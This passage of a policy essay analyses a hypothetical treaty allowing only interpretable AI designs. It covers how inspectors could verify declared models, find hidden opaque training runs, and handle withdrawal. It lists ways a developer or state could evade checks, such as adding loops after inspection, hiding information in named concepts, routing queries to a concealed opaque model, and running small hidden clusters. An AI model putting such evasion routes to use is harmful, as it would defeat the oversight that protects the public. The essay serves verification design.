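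Two clauses in the draft could include a design rule. One creates a list of approved techniques, including architectures, and forbids any others in supervised runs. The other lets the technical body authorise runs above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology. A treaty on designs could approve only interpretable architectures for general-purpose models and let those exceed the limit, while keeping the limit for opaque ones.

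States would give up much less under this treaty than under a halt, because they could keep developing AI. But cheating would be harder to spot. Any very large training run is suspicious during a halt, whatever it produces, but under a design treaty such runs would be routine, and inspectors would have to find out what kind of model each one was training. The draft also relies partly on interviewing AI researchers and tracking where they work, which would reveal less when thousands of them have legitimate jobs training large models.

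The research limits would also need rewriting. They cover work that would sharply reduce the compute needed for highly capable general-purpose systems, and this could include attempts to narrow the capability gap, G. Parties to a design treaty would want to encourage that work, although some results, such as better training data, would also improve opaque models.

Governments would need to verify that each declared model meets the treaty's design rule, that the model in use is the declared one, and that nobody is secretly training an opaque model.

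### Does the declared model meet the rule?

The draft lets inspectors review training code and data on site and request copies of the model, so they could examine the weights. How much they could learn from the weights depends on the rule.

| Possible rule | How inspectors would check it | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero | Count the weights | Build a sparse model too large for anyone to trace |
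| Limited processing between written tokens | Calculate it from the architecture and the number of loops | Add loops after the inspection |
| 90% of each token's score comes from concepts | Run the model on sample text and add up the shares | Use mostly unnamed concepts |
| Every concept's name is accurate | Test the concepts one by one and judge the results | Carry extra information in a named concept |

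A short program can count the zeros among a model's weights, and everyone who runs it will get the same answer. The count shows how sparse the model is, but not whether anyone understands it. OpenAI's team could not keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, so a much larger model could pass a sparsity test and still be unreadable. Capping the number of nonzero weights would prevent this, but it would also limit the model's capability.

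Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, and opaque computation can bypass them all through the leftover channel. Checking the names takes judgement, and two experts could honestly disagree about whether the label "sports" describes everything a concept does. Such disagreements would be a nuisance between companies and a domestic regulator, but they would be worse between rival states, because a cheating country could present its violation as an honest disagreement.

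Inspections can also leak secrets. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees this as a serious barrier to any international body that approves new AI systems. Such a body would have to examine a developer's most sensitive methods, and the United States would assume that inspectors from China, or secretly working for it, would pass them on. The leaked methods could then speed up a hidden project. A design rule makes this problem especially serious because inspectors would have to see the architecture itself.

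Confidential computing might help, because it runs a program inside protected hardware that hides the data from outsiders and provides evidence of which program ran. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme that includes a data centre whose equipment both sides have checked. A program there could count a model's zero weights and release only a pass or a fail. It could help much less with checking concept names if people had to study the concepts themselves. A rule that a machine can check therefore also exposes fewer secrets.

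Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their estimate covers computing rules in general, and for a rule about AI designs, researchers would also have to agree on what counts as interpretable.

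### Is the declared model the one in use?

A developer could pass the inspection with an interpretable model and then use an opaque one. It could also let the interpretable model send difficult questions to an opaque model elsewhere.

One remedy is to rerun some of the work. The operator records the inputs and outputs, and inspectors put a random sample of the inputs through the model they examined to see whether the outputs match. If an opaque model secretly produces a fraction f of the answers, the chance that n reruns miss all of them is

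(1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1%, 300 reruns have about a 5% chance of missing the substitution, assuming the records are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking their completeness by monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This method supplies raw evidence of what the chips did, but other tools would have to establish whether their activity complied with the treaty.

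Ideally, the chips would report what they were running. Scher (2025) warned in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, that current chips aren't secure enough for this, because the state trying to deceive the inspectors may own them. The draft cites an estimate that chips able to withstand tampering by such a state would take two to five years to develop.

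Scher also discussed slowing the connections between groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, but large training runs would become very inefficient. This is a promising way to enforce a halt on training, but it does little to enforce a rule about designs, since opaque models can also answer questions over slow connections.

Military and intelligence sites would be the hardest to check. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access there and relies more on automated methods, which is probably the only way to get governments to sign. But governments would also be most tempted to use a more capable opaque model at these sites.

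### Is anyone hiding an opaque model?

No treaty could get rid of every opaque model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft allows people to keep using these models and limits only how much further they can train them.

That concession would be a problem for a design treaty. The best downloadable model is only 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, while a G of 100 would put an interpretable model about 14 months behind. Until the permitted models caught up, a state could gain an advantage by running an opaque model it had already downloaded, without needing a secret training run.

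Whether inspectors could find a secret run depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. These data centres need cooling towers or water chillers that are unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

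Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether data centers could be hidden underwater, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them there on the scale that frontier training requires.

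Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Inspectors can also work from the number of chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A tiny fraction of those would be enough for the hidden runs that matter most to a design treaty.

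Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding small sites, though small projects employ fewer people who might talk. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues chose not to include payments, which governments might see as bribing their citizens to defect.

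### Why a larger sacrifice requires finer detection

Suppose a treaty permits interpretable training runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP. If G is 100 to 1,000, the range estimated for weight-sparse transformers, a hidden opaque run of 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP would produce an equally capable model. The table shows how many H100s such a run would need to finish in 90 days at the speed the draft assumes.

| G | Hidden run that matches 10²⁶ FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | How visible the site would be |
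|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | Satellites would probably find it unless someone disguised it |
| 10 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | Hard to distinguish from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | Slightly too large for one container |
| 1,000 | 10²³ FLOP | 13 | Small enough that the draft wouldn't require anyone to declare it |

These hidden runs are the same size as the draft's limits, 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ for further training of old ones. So even if a design treaty permitted runs a hundred times larger than the draft does, its inspectors would still need to detect runs at least as small as those limits. Some other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspections designed to catch runs of that size would miss the hidden ones.

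At a G of 100, the limit of 16 chips would still be enough, because an undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to match the permitted model. At a G of 1,000, the same cluster would need only 73 days. Restoring the two-year delay would require lowering the limit to 1.6 chips, which would mean registering nearly every H100 in the world. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall to 8, but they already expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

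The general condition is simple. Let R be the largest interpretable run the treaty permits and D the largest opaque run that inspectors could miss. Cheating can produce a better model than the treaty allows whenever

G × D > R.

A site just under the satellite threshold, with almost 10,000 H100s, could complete a run of nearly 8×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. With a G of 2, the treaty could remove the advantage of cheating by permitting interpretable runs of 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of Grok 4's training compute. With a G of 100, it would have to permit 8×10²⁷ FLOP, about 16 times Grok 4's. A higher limit for interpretable models therefore makes cheating less attractive than it would be under a halt, but it is sensible only if those models are safer.

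The range for G comes from very small models. At 10²⁶ FLOP, G could be lower, which would make the hidden run larger, or higher, which would make it smaller. The table also counts only the final training run. A secret project would need more chips for experiments and for using the finished model. It would also need skilled researchers, and somebody might notice their absence from other work. To get ahead, a cheater would have to train a more capable model than the treaty permits. At a G of 100, a hidden site with 1,300 chips could train the equivalent of an interpretable model ten times larger than the treaty allows, a lead of about seven months at the central growth rate.

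States would therefore have to choose between a design that is easier to inspect and one that makes cheating easier to detect. A weight-sparse model is the easiest to inspect, but it leaves its owner most exposed to a rival's hidden opaque model. With a design like Steerling-8B, which has a G between 1 and 10, a cheater would need roughly 1,300 to 13,000 chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding. But its concept names and leftover channel are much harder to check. Research that lowered the G of sparse models would ease this problem, as would a reliable automatic test for concept names.

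### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps so far. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance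 (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of this limits how either country trains or designs its models. But the incident channel resembles an early stage of the path to a treaty in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. On that path, the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Next they negotiate limits on training while testing verification methods together, and only afterwards turn those commitments into an international agreement.

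The two countries are moving away from the draft's terms on chips, which would presume approval for sales between members, partly as a reward for joining. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition over AI. Export controls may slow a hidden Chinese project, but they also give China a reason to build a supply chain that inspectors can't see.

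### States outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A rule requiring weight-sparse transformers would use up 14 to 21 months of that lead.

The draft would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities where a state was trying to build superintelligence. Export controls can plausibly keep a country from acquiring 13,000 chips, but keeping it from acquiring 130 would be much harder. Members would also find it much harder to justify a military strike on a small opaque project when they were training far larger models themselves.

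This gets worse over time as the compute needed for a given performance falls. Carlsmith uses an older estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused completely, a rogue project with 10% of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Under a design treaty with a G of 100, a rogue opaque project with 1% of the leader's compute would match the leader from the start.

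### What restraint costs

Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks its advocates should acknowledge its downsides, including the delay to the benefits of safe AI. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks reductions of this size would be easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. A design treaty would delay the benefits less than a halt would, but it would lower the risk only if people used what they could read in the models to make them safer.

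Surveillance is a greater concern. Carlsmith finds even monitoring chips somewhat frightening, and thinks that making sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require much more frightening surveillance. Searching for clusters of 13 chips would raise a similar problem. A large G would therefore endanger liberty as well as the treaty, because institutions that could find every small cluster would have enormous power, which they could abuse. That seems a strong reason to start with a design that needs less policing, even if it is less interpretable.

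Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states. The leading country might have to share its methods with inspectors or give its rivals time to catch up. Whistleblower protections depend on the government enforcing them, so a secret project would probably be less likely to be exposed in a country without a free press.

Carlsmith still thinks an agreement may be easier than the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma suggests. In one example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing against a patient rival adds 40 percentage points of risk, which can easily outweigh the benefits of winning. The two countries are then in an assurance game, where verification would help. It would not help with a leader who thinks the risk is imaginary and would race anyway.

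### Withdrawal and relaxation

A treaty on designs should have some way to end, since research might solve the problem it is meant to manage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would lapse. Their exit clauses mainly cover members who want to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

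Finke assumes a cap on training compute that parties would raise as the risks fell. The condition for raising it should, in Finke's order of priority, track the real danger, preserve each country's sovereignty, make it clear to everyone when it has been met, and have a precedent in earlier treaties. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger but harder to verify. One condition Finke considers would require an AI model above some level of capability whose outputs people could explain with a complete set of intelligible features. That is close to the definition of an interpretable design, and for both, nobody has agreed how to test whether the explanation is complete. Finke doesn't recommend this or any other specific research milestone.

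Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Under a treaty on designs, the organisation could track G and progress in explaining opaque models after training. If G fell close to 1, developers would lose almost nothing by following the rule, and it could stay in force without much policing. If researchers could reliably explain opaque models after training, the ban on them would no longer serve a purpose.

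The parties would also have to decide how quickly a member could leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the other members could make sure the departing state didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. If G is large, even four months could be too long for a member facing an outsider, because the outsider would need only a small cluster. But a shorter period would also help a member that planned to cheat openly, since it could prepare an opaque project in secret and give notice just before starting the training run.
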